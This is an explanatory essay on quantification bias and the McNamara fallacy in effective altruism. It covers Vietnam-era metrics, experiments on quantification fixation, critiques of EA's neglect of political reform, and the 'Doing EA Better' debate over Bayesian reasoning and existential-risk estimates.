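# Quantification bias in effective altruism

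## What is quantification bias, and how is it related to the McNamara fallacy?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its members compare charities and whole causes largely by estimating their cost-effectiveness, or how much good a given sum of money does. The standard example is the insecticide-treated bednet. An analyst uses the price of a net and the malaria rates before and after distribution to calculate the cost per case of malaria averted. *The Allure of the Measurable*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the bednet's appeal to this simplicity.

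When outcomes are uncertain, effective altruists usually reason with expected value, the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A grant with a one-in-ten chance of saving 500 lives, and otherwise saving none, has an expected value of 50 lives and so ranks above a grant that is certain to save 40. Sometimes the probabilities come from counting past cases, but often they are credences, degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. Reasoning about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects, relies mostly on credences because nobody can run a trial to measure how often an intervention prevents extinction.

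Quantification bias is the tendency to give quantified considerations more weight, relative to unquantified ones, than their importance and reliability justify. A careful measurement is often better evidence than an impression, and giving it more weight for that reason is not a bias. Critics inside the movement, notably in the 2023 post "Doing EA Better", say that EA gives quantified considerations more weight than this justifies. Defenders answer that a rough explicit number is better than a hidden judgement.

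Tricia Wang, an ethnographer who advises companies on technology, used the phrase "quantification bias" in a TEDxCambridge talk on big data, dated to September 2016 in Pound's *Cornell Notes for Ontario Extend* (2022). She introduced it as her own term for an unconscious habit of valuing the measurable over the immeasurable. A writer for EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers who work in industry, also credits her with the term, though someone else may have used it earlier. Her main example was Nokia. In 2009, after long fieldwork among migrants in Chinese cities, she told the company that even very poor people there would soon want smartphones. Nokia replied that its millions of data points showed no such demand and that her sample of 100 was too weak to take seriously. This account comes from Wang, whom Nokia overruled, and a company can have good reasons to distrust a sample of 100. It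 is still a plausible case of bias because, according to Wang, Nokia had designed its surveys on the assumption that people did not know what a smartphone was, so the surveys could hardly have picked up the demand.

### Three errors under one name

People use the phrase for at least three mistakes, which need different cures.

Omitting an unmeasured effect amounts to counting it as zero. Suppose a donor has two options. Option A has a measured benefit of 10 and no other benefit. Option B has a measured benefit of 4, plus an unmeasured one that the donor thinks lies between 0 and 20, with a mean of 10. The donor picks A, by 10 to 4, when counting only measured benefits, but picks B, by 14 to 10, after adding the mean estimate of the unmeasured one. The first comparison sets the unmeasured benefit at zero, the lowest value the donor thought possible.

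*The Allure of the Measurable* accuses EA of overlooking what is hard to measure in its work on malaria. It compares bednets with a long project to reform a health system through public health education, more clinics, and draining the swamps where mosquitoes breed. Such a project might reduce malaria and then the next disease too, but no one can put a precise figure on its benefits, so the post argues that EA's tools and culture will "almost always favor the bednet". The post explains how EA could overlook such reforms, but it doesn't give even a rough estimate of what they achieve, so it doesn't establish that bednets are less cost-effective. In the comments, an employee of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, objected that many effective altruists work on problems where results can't be measured as they can for bednets, such as the development of advanced AI.

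Even careful people can leave things out. Planners who want to build an overpass will struggle to produce data on the lost beauty of a city, the effect of noise on people's well-being or the harm to a community that a wall cuts in two. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) writes in *The Limits of Data* that in policy work, anything hard to measure "can start to fade from sight".

A person can also know about both considerations and still give too much weight to the quantified one. Jono, in the illustrated newsletter *The McNamara Fallacy*, gives the example of bicycles. Handling, reliability and upkeep all matter to a rider, but weight is the easiest to measure and compare, so it tends to crowd out the others. Suppose the donor accepts the mean of 10 for B's unmeasured benefit but gives each unit of it half the weight of a measured unit. B then scores 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, and A wins, as it would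 with any weight below 0.6. Omitting the benefit is arithmetically the same as giving it a weight of zero, but pointing it out will not help a donor who already knows about it. Psychologists have tested for this overweighting in experiments and call it quantification fixation.

False precision is the opposite failing, in which people treat a guess as a measurement. The donor writes 10 in the empty cell, adds it to the 4 and reports a total of 14, without mentioning that the true value for that cell could be anywhere from 0 to 20. A colleague who compares B's 14 with A's 10 can't tell that most of the 14 is a guess.

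### Yankelovich's four steps

The McNamara fallacy is an older idea. It consists in deciding on what is easy to measure and treating the rest as unimportant or nonexistent. The name refers to Robert McNamara, who was president of the Ford Motor Company and then, from 1961 to 1968, US secretary of defense. Daniel Yankelovich, a social scientist who had founded a marketing research firm, coined it in a speech to the Sales Executives Club of New York on October 15, 1971. It was in print a month later, in the magazine *Sales Management*, and Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes* transcribes the passage. Yankelovich described a descent in four steps:

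1. Measure whatever is easy to measure. Yankelovich had no quarrel with this as far as it goes.
2. Disregard what one cannot measure, or give it an arbitrary number. He called this "artificial and misleading".
3. Presume that what is hard to measure is not very important, which he called "blindness".
4. Say that it does not exist. This was "suicide".

People may set something aside for convenience because no one has a figure for it. The McNamara fallacy is to then presume that it is unimportant, which is a claim about the world that nobody has checked.

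George Goodman, who wrote about finance as "Adam Smith", soon repeated the steps and credited Yankelovich in a passage that Goodreads' *Supermoney Quotes* reproduces. Later writers often cite Yankelovich's 1972 work *Corporate Priorities*, as Stavrow does in a personal blog post, *The McNamara Fallacy*, but the speech and the magazine article came first.

Yankelovich had seen this happen at Ford. According to Jono's account, he gave the company research on small cars that combined figures with findings about what small cars meant to people. While assessing it, Ford dropped the findings about meaning and kept the demographic figures, which mattered less. Yankelovich added that he meant no disrespect to McNamara, whom he called "a brilliant and dedicated man".

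### What the Americans counted in Vietnam

Most retellings illustrate the fallacy with the Vietnam War. The war had no front lines, so captured ground, the obvious measure of progress in the Second World War, was of little use to American commanders. In the familiar version, they relied instead on the body count, the number of enemy soldiers killed, and neglected everything else. In one much-repeated story, Edward Lansdale, an Air Force general, told McNamara in 1962 that his list of measures lacked an "x-factor". McNamara reportedly pencilled it in, asked what it was, learned that it was the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese, and erased it.

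The command in Saigon did go on to measure such things. Daddis (2009), in *No Sure Victory*, a dissertation on how the US Army measured its progress, calls the view that the army simply used body counts an "inaccurate simplification". McNamara and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, set goals for 1966 that included increasing the share of the population living in secure areas, though General William Westmoreland, the American commander, put wearing down the enemy's forces first. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, who relies heavily on Daddis's later book, reports that the command took in more than 180 measures. They covered popular opinion and the training of South Vietnamese troops, and the Hamlet Evaluation System rated each hamlet's progress in pacification. Staff had more data than they knew how to interpret.

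The Americans' calculations failed because they misjudged the enemy. Westmoreland's strategy aimed at a "crossover point", at which the Americans would be removing enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam could, or would, replace them. Askonas argues that headquarters estimated the number killed to within fifteen or twenty percent, but badly underestimated how many deaths the North Vietnamese would accept and how far they could control their losses by declining to fight. Michael Mandelbaum, in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *The Vietnam War in Retrospect* (2025), likewise names the communists' will to fight as the most important factor, and one that nobody could translate into numbers. The Americans didn't quite omit this factor, since their strategy took account of the enemy's tolerance of losses, but they guessed badly at what that tolerance was.

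The generals thought worse of the count than Askonas does. In a poll quoted in Wikipedia's *Vietnam War body count controversy*, 61 percent of those who had commanded in Vietnam said it was "often inflated". The two views are closer than they look because, on Askonas's account, most of the inflation came from small infantry patrols, while artillery and bombing, where assessment was more conservative, supplied the largest share of the total. The count did real damage in the field. Officers held commands for six or twelve months, too short to show progress in building up local government, and the body count was the one figure they could reliably raise. In Operation Speedy Express, the 9th Division reported 10,899 enemy dead but found only 748 weapons. Askonas treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. That is a separate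 problem from neglecting what one cannot measure, although the pursuit of a higher body count did crowd out the political work.

Historians also disagree about McNamara's own part. According to the *Introduction* to *"I Made Mistakes"*, a study of his Vietnam policy, his early calculations about the defense budget and the balance of payments led him, in 1962 and 1963, to plan for withdrawal. Later he doubted the bombing and troop deployments that he publicly recommended, but kept his doubts to himself out of loyalty to the president. Mandelbaum partly blames assumptions that most American officials shared, above all the domino theory, the belief that a communist victory in South Vietnam would cause neighbouring countries to fall to communism one after another. *In the Mind of McNamara*, Mark Moyar's review of a new biography in the Washington Free Beacon, says that most historians agree that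 McNamara mismanaged the war but disagree about how. Moyar, who takes a side in this dispute and believes the war was winnable, argues that McNamara held the generals back and misused statistics to defend pauses in the bombing.

None of this clears McNamara of the fallacy. Even the revisionist *Introduction* calls his failure to consider Hanoi's motives a "remarkable oversight". But if his cost figures supported withdrawal and he continued the war out of loyalty, the war is much weaker evidence that relying on numbers does harm than textbooks suggest.

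### Why curing omission can cause false precision

As Yankelovich described it, the McNamara fallacy consists of leaving out what hasn't been measured and making excuses for doing so. It doesn't include overweighting, since a rider can think too much about a bicycle's weight without denying that handling exists. It doesn't include false precision either, though Yankelovich came close to it when he wrote that the unmeasured thing is either disregarded or given "an arbitrary quantitative value". Popular versions, such as Jono's list of the steps, often omit this clause, which is the only hint that a number can be the problem. An arbitrary number becomes false precision when people forget that it was a guess. A planner who remembers that 10 was a guess can still use it, and can check whether the decision would change at 2 or at 18.

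The natural way to fix an omission is to guess the missing value. In the donor's case this works, because replacing the blank with a 10 changes the choice from A to B. Better measurement would be safer, but Nguyen argues that institutions that collect data at scale systematically leave out certain kinds of information. Anyone who wants a total therefore has to guess some values, and even leaving a blank amounts to guessing zero. But a guess entered in the same column and units as the measurements looks just like one of them.

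Mistaking an estimate for a measurement can hide the value of further research, as the donor's example shows. Suppose B's unmeasured benefit is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 20. B then turns out worse than A whenever that benefit is below 6, which is 30 percent of the time. B is still the better bet, with a mean of 14. But a donor who could learn the true value before choosing would take A in the bad cases and B in the rest, for an average of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 17 = 14.9. Finding out is therefore worth up to 0.9, almost a tenth of A's value. A colleague who takes the 14 for a measurement sees no value in finding out, so nobody commissions the study.

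A more serious mistake is possible if the 10 was never a considered average, only somebody's first attempt. The usual correction starts from a prior, the estimate or probability distribution held before a particular piece of evidence is taken into account. Shrinkage means moving an estimate towards the prior, by more the noisier the estimate is. Say that benefits of this sort average 2, with a standard deviation of 4, and that the first attempt has a standard error of 8. If both distributions are normal (bell-shaped), the corrected estimate weights each figure by the variance of the other:

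(4² × 10 + 8² × 2) / (4² + 8²) = 288 / 80 = 3.6

B is now worth 7.6 in total, so A is the better choice. If the 10 had come from a careful study with a standard error of 1, shrinkage would have reduced it only to about 9.5, and B would have been the better choice at 13.5. The same estimate can support either decision, depending on how someone arrived at it, and readers can't tell which decision it supports if the cell shows only a 10.

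## Do people overweight numbers, and does effective altruism?

The best evidence that people overweight numbers comes from *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024), which reports 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants. The researchers preregistered every experiment, recording the hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. In the standard design, a participant chooses between two options, each better on one of two attributes. The researchers randomly pick one attribute to show as a number and show the other in words, icons or a bar chart that carries the same information. Anyone who cared only about the content would choose the same option in either version, but participants chose an option more often when the attribute it was better on was shown as a number. The researchers call this quantification fixation.

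Comparing two versions can show that format matters, but not which version distorts people's preferences, so Experiment 2 added two baselines. Its 2,000 participants imagined promoting one of two software engineers. One had a 95 percent chance of advancing in the firm and a 70 percent chance of staying, and the other had chances of 80 and 90 percent. The verbal versions replaced percentages with phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely", and the researchers told participants which percentage each phrase stood for. With both attributes in numbers, 27.9 percent chose the engineer more likely to advance. With both in words, 32.7 percent did, a difference that could be due to chance. But the share rose to 44.2 percent when only advancement was a number, and fell to 21.8 percent when only retention was. Most people preferred the engineer more likely to stay, but format alone changed the choice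 of at least a fifth of participants.

The table gives the results of the eight main experiments. Each row shows how many participants chose the named option when its stronger attribute was given as a number, and how many chose it when its weaker attribute was.

| Option | Stronger attribute numbered | Weaker attribute numbered | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel with the better rating and higher price | 51.6% | 33.0% | 18.6 |
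| Intern with the better management grade | 83.8% | 68.9% | 14.9 |
| Better-connected conference site | 78.0% | 60.8% | 17.2 |
| Engineer likelier to advance | 44.2% | 21.8% | 22.4 |
| Worker with the better maths score | 66.5% | 54.5% | 12.0 |
| Charity with the better finance score, in person | 56.7% | 41.4% | 15.3 |
| Charity with the better finance score, national sample | 56.0% | 25.9% | 30.1 |
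| Park with the greater benefit, round numbers | 84.1% | 75.0% | 9.1 |
| Park with the greater benefit, awkward numbers | 72.7% | 78.4% | −5.7 |

In the charity experiments, participants decided which of two environmental charities would receive a real dollar from the researchers. The Natural Resources Defense Council scored better on accountability and finance, and The Nature Conservancy scored better on culture and community. Among 701 people who took part in person, 56.7 percent chose the Natural Resources Defense Council when the finance score was given as a number, compared with 41.4 percent when the culture score was. In a nationally representative sample of 602 American adults, the figures were 56.0 and 25.9 percent. A version on social media drew only 236 of the planned 1,000 participants, and its gap of about 13 points fell just short of statistical significance. Participants were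 not giving their own money, and neither score measures how much good a donation does, so these experiments are only a loose guide to how people compare charities by cost-effectiveness.

Only the hiring experiment had a right answer. Participants picked a worker and earned five cents for every trivia question the worker had answered correctly. They saw each worker's scores in a maths game and in one about judging angles, and the maths scores were the better predictor. Participants who saw the angles score as a number chose worse workers and earned about 6 percent less. Those who saw the maths score as a number benefited from favouring it. Quantification fixation therefore does harm when the less informative attribute is the one given as a number, and the experiment doesn't show how often that happens outside the laboratory.

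### Why numbers win

Chang and colleagues think people give numbers more weight mainly because numbers are easy to compare. Anyone can subtract 70 from 90, but finding the difference between "likely" and "highly likely" takes an extra step. Experiment 4 tested this by making some numbers harder to compare. Participants chose which of two parks a city should build, one scoring higher on benefit to the community and the other on efficiency. They saw scores on one of these measures as numbers and on the other as bars. For some, the numbers were 75/100 and 25/100, while others saw the equivalent 51/68 and 23/92. With the round numbers, showing benefit numerically raised support for the high-benefit park from 75.0 to 84.1 percent. With the awkward ones, it lowered support from 78.4 to 72.7 percent. The researchers describe the effect as weakened, though on these figures it slightly reversed. Participants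 seem to have relied more on the bars when the fractions were hard to work out.

Chang and colleagues also asked participants in the national sample how comfortable they were with numbers, for example how good they were at calculating a 15 percent tip. The gap between the two versions was about ten percentage points wider for each extra point on this six-point scale. Scores on a four-question maths test made no detectable difference, but the average participant got only 1.25 questions right, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who are very good at maths. Effective altruists are presumably more comfortable with numbers than most people. If the pattern holds for them, they are more prone to the bias than average, but the study did not sample them.

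The effect doesn't seem to arise because people take a number as a sign that an attribute is important. When participants compared restaurants, 72.4 percent called cost the more important attribute when cost was given as a number, and 76.4 percent did when travel time was. The effect also didn't depend on the number looking exact, since it persisted when the researchers replaced a price of $35 with a range of $25 to $45. This matters for effective altruism because giving a range is a standard precaution against false precision, but on this evidence it won't stop readers from giving the numbered attribute too much weight.

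Noticing that the two attributes differ by the same amount doesn't help much either. In an experiment in the paper's *Supplementary Materials*, 77.6 percent of participants noticed this, and drawing attention to it did not weaken the effect. Another experiment there fits the theory less well. Participants decided whether to book a single hotel, with no second hotel to compare it with. Even so, 72.4 percent chose the expensive hotel when its rating was given as a number, compared with 40.2 percent when its price was. There was no clear difference for the cheap hotel. Participants may have compared the hotel with the range of prices and ratings on the website, but the result suggests that ease of comparison is only part of the explanation, as Chang and colleagues also suspect.

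In all these experiments, somebody had already measured both attributes and only the format varied, so the experiments test overweighting but not omission. Chang and colleagues say future work should examine whether people neglect attributes that are hard to compare. A grantmaker weighing bednets against a political campaign has no bar chart of the campaign's benefits, which could make the bias stronger than in the laboratory. But the grantmaker, unlike the participants, also has a good reason to trust the measured benefit more.

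It is also unclear how widely the finding applies. Katy Milkman, one of the researchers, told the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton that it holds at least in "our culture", where people are used to seeing everything scored. No other team seems to have published a direct replication or a challenge. The closest later experiment, *Words or Numbers?* (2025), instead tests whether people value an uncertain option less when its likelihood is given in words rather than numbers.

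### When people dislike numbers

People may also resist numbers when quantifying something feels distasteful, and Chang and colleagues suggest that quantification fixation could disappear or reverse in moral choices. Their charity experiments showed no reversal, though few people are likely to be offended by a score for financial accountability.

In a conference poster, *When Measuring Backfires*, Draga and Ruttan found more resistance when the number described a charity's effect on people. They first asked 110 people what they would most want to know before giving to a mental health organisation. Numerical accounts of its effectiveness, descriptions of its effectiveness, and its values tied as the top three answers. In a second study, 381 people read about a charity or a business that either described its impact or scored it from 1 to 100. Participants rated the charity as warmer and more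 ethical than the business only when it described its impact.

Donors who calculate may also harm their reputations. *Does maximizing good make people look bad?* (2025) reports seven studies in which participants judged people who deliberated about cost-effectiveness to be less moral, and less desirable as social partners, than people who empathised with recipients. When the researchers drew attention to reputation, participants were more likely to give to causes that evoked more empathy but were less cost-effective.

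People can have quantification fixation without giving too much weight to cost-effectiveness. Donors often prefer charities with low administrative costs, and an overhead ratio is a number that is easy to judge, but *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* points out that low overhead is different from doing a lot of good per dollar. Effective altruism arose partly to correct such mistakes, and its members may overweight cost-effectiveness figures even though most donors give them too little attention. The social penalty for calculating is also likely to be smaller in a movement that admires calculation, and may even become a reward.

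### Does effective altruism neglect political change?

The best-known criticism of this kind is that the movement neglects political and institutional reform because trials can't measure it. A randomised controlled trial randomly assigns people or villages to receive a programme or not, then compares the two groups. Clough (2015), in *Effective altruism's political blind spot*, argues that such trials often miss what charities do to the state services around them. Suppose a charity opens a clinic beside a government hospital. If the patients who complained loudest move to the clinic, officials may feel less pressure to maintain the hospital, and it gets worse for everyone who still depends on it. A trial that compares people who were offered the clinic with people who weren't can measure the clinic's benefit but miss the hospital's decline, because the decline affects both groups.

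The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues in *Effective Altruism and Its Critics* that trials suit projects an organisation can repeat across hundreds or thousands of people or villages, but not national campaigns or reforms to a whole country's institutions. When Gabriel wrote, all but one of the top charities recommended by GiveWell and Giving What We Can, two organisations that advise donors, worked on neglected tropical diseases, a field with plenty of trials. A bias towards what trials can measure would produce such a list, but so would an unbiased search if treating these diseases were the best use of the money, so the list alone doesn't prove bias.

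Gabriel reserves the term "quantification bias" for a narrower complaint about the disability-adjusted life year, a unit that combines years lost to early death with years lived in poor health. He imagines a donor choosing between two national plans against HIV. One spends everything on condoms, while the other spends 10 percent on drugs for people who already have the virus. Condoms prevent more harm per dollar, but people may be better off in a society where the sick can hope for treatment. A calculation in life years leaves out that hope, even if every figure in it is correct.

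He also argues that the movement's own reasoning should favour politics. According to estimates he cites, trade protectionism costs people in the poorest countries around $100 billion a year. If so, a campaign with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of removing those costs for one year has an expected value of $10 million. This is a good argument against ignoring trade policy just because no trial has tested it. But the one-in-ten-thousand chance is invented here as an example, and real campaigners would have little better to go on. If the chance were one in a million, the expected value would be $100,000.

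Brian Berkey, a philosopher at the Wharton School, replies that effective altruism does not rule out institutional reform, which would be the right choice whenever it did the most good. He doubts that it usually does. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he says that attempts to reform whole systems often fail, and compares the donor to a doctor who should treat a wounded soldier even while others protest against the war. An individual also has to consider how many others will join. If too few people support a revolution to give it a real chance, joining does little good, even if its success would do a great deal.

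Freiman (2025), in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, illustrates this reply with the example of a lake where hundreds of children are drowning. A volunteer can help build a fence around it or work as a lifeguard. There will be either enough fence builders without this volunteer or too few even with one more, so the volunteer should save children. If helping with the fence would do more good, effective altruism already recommends that. Freiman concludes that the critics either ask for useless activism or agree with effective altruism without noticing.

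Freiman's lake example answers critics who think that everyone has a duty to work on root causes, whatever the results, but it doesn't answer the charge of quantification bias. Freiman stipulates that one more builder makes no difference, and in politics nobody knows whether that is true. If someone has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the builder who completes the fence, and the fence saves 10,000 children, they save ten in expectation, perhaps more than a lifeguard would. The argument also applies to an individual with a few hours or dollars, whereas Gabriel points out that the movement's donors include foundations with billions to spend, which could hire the builders.

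Berkey and Freiman defend a principle, while the charge of bias is about how the movement estimates an uncertain political benefit in practice. Crary (2024) says that effective altruists often judge justice movements ineffective without having the resources to make that judgement. If she is right, they have taken the third of Yankelovich's steps, from not measuring something to presuming that it matters little. She would need to show that they make this judgement because figures are missing, since someone can also doubt a campaign because of its record or its chances of success.

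The problem also exists outside effective altruism. Horvath (2024), in *Philanthropy by the Numbers*, traces the demand for measurable results to American philanthropists of the 1990s, before the movement existed. By 2008, half of all foundations, and 84 percent of those with more than $400 million, regularly conducted formal evaluations of their grantees. Horvath says that political advocacy and community building tended to lose out as funders rewarded what grantees could prove with numbers.

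### Where the money goes and who calculates

Effective altruists fund work that no trial can assess. Halstead, Schubert and colleagues (2017), replying to Gabriel in *Effective altruism*, reject his picture of a movement built on trials and life-year estimates, saying its causes and methods are much broader. *Effective Altruism and the Strategic Ambiguity of ‘Doing Good’* (2023) likewise calls it a common misunderstanding that the movement focuses on global poverty. Gabriel himself reports that Open Philanthropy used natural experiments, which use differences that no researcher assigned, to conclude that campaigning for prison reform in the United States was cost-effective.

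Some of the money has gone directly into politics. In 2022, a committee funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spent $11 million on Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who ran for Congress in Oregon and lost the primary, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022). Electing one sympathetic candidate falls far short of the structural reforms that Gabriel and Crary have in mind, but a trial could hardly have justified the spending.

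These cases refute the claim that the movement counts every unmeasured benefit as zero. They don't show what share of its money goes to such work. That would require a current breakdown of grants by cause, and even a breakdown would not settle whether the movement gives political change too little weight, because a funder can spend heavily on politics and still undervalue it, or spend nothing after looking carefully and finding better uses for the money.

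Many effective altruist funders calculate less than their reputation suggests. *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on how effective altruists reason, cites Nick Beckstead's statement that rough explicit calculations backed only a "minority" of grants at the Future Fund, which he ran and Bankman-Fried funded. The essay adds that Open Philanthropy divides its money among several moral and empirical outlooks instead of maximising one explicit expected value, and that 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, looks for proxies for expected value. Gabriel wrote that GiveWell had already cut its reliance on cost per life year and said that it preferred conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of analysis.

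A grant made without a calculation is evidence that the funder was willing to act on judgement, but numbers may still have shaped the decision. Beckstead also said that he kept "standard numbers" in the background for many applications, including estimates of how likely different existential risks are and how much anyone can do about them. A funder who chose AI risk partly because of such an estimate can pick among AI projects without calculating anything, so counting the grants that came with calculations will understate how much numbers mattered.

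## What did "Doing EA Better" say against numbers, and how have defenders replied?

Some effective altruists think the problem is how the movement reasons, regardless of what it funds. *Doing EA Better*, a post of more than 20,000 words, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023, two months after the collapse of FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. About ten effective altruists, most of whom work on existential risk, contributed to it. They stayed anonymous because they feared losing jobs and funding for their criticism, and they don't all agree with every point.

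"Doing EA Better" credits quantitative thinking with much of EA's power but objects to taking it to extremes, above all by guessing numbers for uncertain things and then trusting them. Its main target is false precision, though it also criticizes omission. It calls the habit of guessing and trusting numbers "Individual Bayesian Thinking", after Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising the probability of a belief given new evidence. Someone who thinks this way gives each belief a probability and tries to apply the theorem mentally in everyday life.

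A long comment under the post answers this part of the post almost paragraph by paragraph. The commenter, who teaches rationality techniques, doesn't know anyone who lives by such a method. Bayesians treat Bayes' theorem as a standard for good reasoning and seldom do the arithmetic. They might ask how surprised they would be by an event, or imagine one world where a claim is true and another where it is false, and check which looks more like ours. For example, if voting were the best way for organisations to make decisions, companies in fiercely competitive industries would probably vote a lot, and the fact that they don't counts against the claim.

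If that is how most effective altruists think, the post caricatures their everyday reasoning. But the comment describes skilled practitioners in one social circle, and the commenter allows that some EA group organisers may teach the cruder reasoning the post criticises. The criticism also applies to published estimates.

### Do guessed numbers crowd out judgement?

*Doing EA Better* argues that people who think almost entirely in numbers either neglect qualitative factors or replace them with "doubtful or even meaningless numbers" because they think something is better than nothing. Its contributors also suspect a social effect. Since one number can only be larger or smaller than another, they suggest, people used to ranking things may come to see ability as a single scale, defer to whoever seems to be at the top, and find little use for diversity. They offer no direct evidence for this link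 and concede in a footnote that other cultural and political factors probably matter a great deal.

The commenter agrees that some people replace a rich intuitive judgement with an oversimplified spreadsheet, but hasn't seen it often. In the commenter's view, words like "fairly confident" already express a degree of belief, and asking what odds the speaker would bet at only makes that degree explicit. During the Covid pandemic, some famous experts confidently recommended a herd immunity strategy, although they were guessing from little evidence. The commenter says that a number may sound more certain than a word, but that this is only a convention of communication.

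The experiments by Chang and colleagues suggest that this convention is hard to unlearn, even for people who know which percentage each phrase stands for. The commenter is right that a verbal judgement can be as baseless as a numerical one, but readers may still give the numerical one too much weight.

### Arbitrary priors and unproven updating

The contributors also argue that a prior can be close to arbitrary when the subject is speculative and evidence is thin. How much this matters depends on how much evidence comes in later. In terms of odds, Bayes' theorem says:

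odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

Suppose two analysts start with credences of 10 percent and 0.1 percent in the same claim, and both see evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The first moves to 53 percent and the second to only 1 percent. After four independent pieces of evidence of that strength, they reach 99.9 and 91 percent, so their starting points matter much less. Researchers on existential risk rarely get that much evidence, so their conclusions can still depend heavily on where they started.

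*EAs should use less Bayesian reasoning*, a later post on the same forum, describes how a bad initial estimate can persist. Someone who starts by putting the chance of a pandemic killing more than a billion people this century at 10 percent may be willing to revise that figure only tenfold with each new fact. If the right figure were one in ten million, that person would need six such facts, all pointing the same way, to reach it.

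The commenter on the earlier post asks how any kind of thinking could do without priors. People who refuse to state a starting point still have one, and it is equally arbitrary whether or not they put a number on it. But an analyst who reports 53 percent without mentioning that she started from 10 percent is being falsely precise, because she hides how much of the result was a guess.

The contributors add that little research has tested whether consciously applying the theorem works better than other ways of thinking. Probabilities are often messy distributions, and revising them properly would mean manipulating large matrices in one's head. They say that even if the brain does something similar unconsciously, people can't necessarily do the sums deliberately. The commenter agrees, since someone catching a ball doesn't consciously solve the equations of motion, and recommends using both intuition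 and explicit reasoning while watching for flaws in each.

Research on forecasting partly fills this gap. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes the Good Judgment Project, which asked more than 2,000 people to estimate the probability of world events and scored their accuracy. The best forecasters beat subject experts and professional intelligence analysts, and in related research an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning noticeably improved accuracy. These results show that people can learn to state and revise useful probabilities, though not that applying Bayes' theorem in their heads is what helps. The best forecasters also did much worse on events more than twelve months away, and most questions about existential risk look much further ahead than that.

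### What the survey of methods found

*Doing EA Better* cites the same survey to support a harsher claim, that existential risk scholars outside EA don't seem to take such probability estimates seriously. Its footnote summarises the survey as concluding that every method is limited or flawed, that the most popular methods are the least rigorous, and that researchers should explain their reasoning so others can evaluate it.

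This summary is roughly fair. Beard and colleagues rated ten methods on four criteria, and each method scored low on at least one. The table gives their ratings for five of the methods. "Uncertainty" refers to how well a method handles uncertainty, and "accessibility" to how easily a small research group can use it.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
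| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Simple model based on past data | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Survey of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured expert elicitation | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large scientific model | High | High | Very low | High |

Forty-five percent of the sources they reviewed relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI. They also found that priors are "disproportionately important" in this field because evidence is sparse, which supports the complaint that the starting points are arbitrary.

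But a low score may mean only that a method is hard to use. Adapting a large scientific model, such as a climate model, scores high on everything except accessibility. Beard and colleagues also support quantification, saying that setting priorities and trading one risk against another "require the quantification of risk". They recommend wider use of structured elicitation, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasons and then revise. They complain that researchers keep repeating poor estimates when better ones exist, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that scholars ignore the estimates.

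Baum, the executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), built on the survey in a reply in the journal *Futures*. Baum splits the probability of an existential catastrophe into two factors: the chance of an initial event, such as a nuclear war, and the chance that the event would cause the collapse of civilisation or worse. If these were 10 and 5 percent, the result would be 0.5 percent. The two need different kinds of analysis, because the second depends on how well survivors cope. GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* notes that past events can't supply the answer, since the most severe catastrophes have never happened.

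Baum also found that the easiest methods to use generally give the worst results, and argued that decision-makers only sometimes need the probability. For example, a cheap safeguard on nuclear launch systems may be worth having at any plausible probability of war. In such cases decision-makers don't have to choose between giving no estimate and guessing, but a funder who has to divide a budget between nuclear war and pandemics still does.

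In their answer, Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted that there is a trade-off between rigour and ease of use, but said that the field could easily improve on both. In their original survey, they had explained that stating one's reasoning and uncertainty takes little extra effort, but researchers fear that admitting doubts will make them look less credible and that showing their reasoning will expose mistakes. If so, researchers have a professional incentive to be falsely precise, and advising them to be careful may not be enough to stop it.

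### Can numbers justify anything?

*Doing EA Better* warns that when data are scarce, people can justify "essentially anything", including waste and immoral acts, by choosing suitable numbers. Beard and colleagues give an example of how much freedom analysts have. Two groups of researchers estimated the risk of a pandemic from laboratory work on influenza viruses. Both used the same simple model, which multiplied the probabilities of a few steps, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. In another case, an analyst of nuclear war openly selected evidence so as not to seem "alarmist", so the temptation to choose suitable numbers can push estimates down as well as up.

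The commenter thinks that numbers make motivated reasoning easier to catch, because a forecast or a bet can turn out to be wrong, while an expert who writes vaguely can nearly always find an interpretation that fits. The commenter also says that the post's own claims about diversity are too vague for any evidence to refute. For existential risk, where outcomes can't show in time who was right, the hope is that people who practise on questions with quick feedback will also reason better about questions without it.

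The influenza dispute fits both accounts. Researchers using the model still reached wildly different answers, but because they had written down their inputs, a critic could work out which ones accounted for the gap. The critic would have had much less to check if one side had written "remote" and the other "serious", or if both had given only a final figure. Forecasters can practise on easier questions, but Beard and colleagues see no obvious way to assess how success at short-term prediction relates to success at long-term prediction. Numbers limit motivated reasoning only if someone checks the inputs or the outcome, and for extinction only the inputs can be checked.

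### Robustness instead of optimality

Finally, "Doing EA Better" argues that using numbers to find the single best strategy suits predictable domains, but that professionals in complex and uncertain ones usually look for strategies that do reasonably well across many possibilities. The long comment doesn't address this argument.

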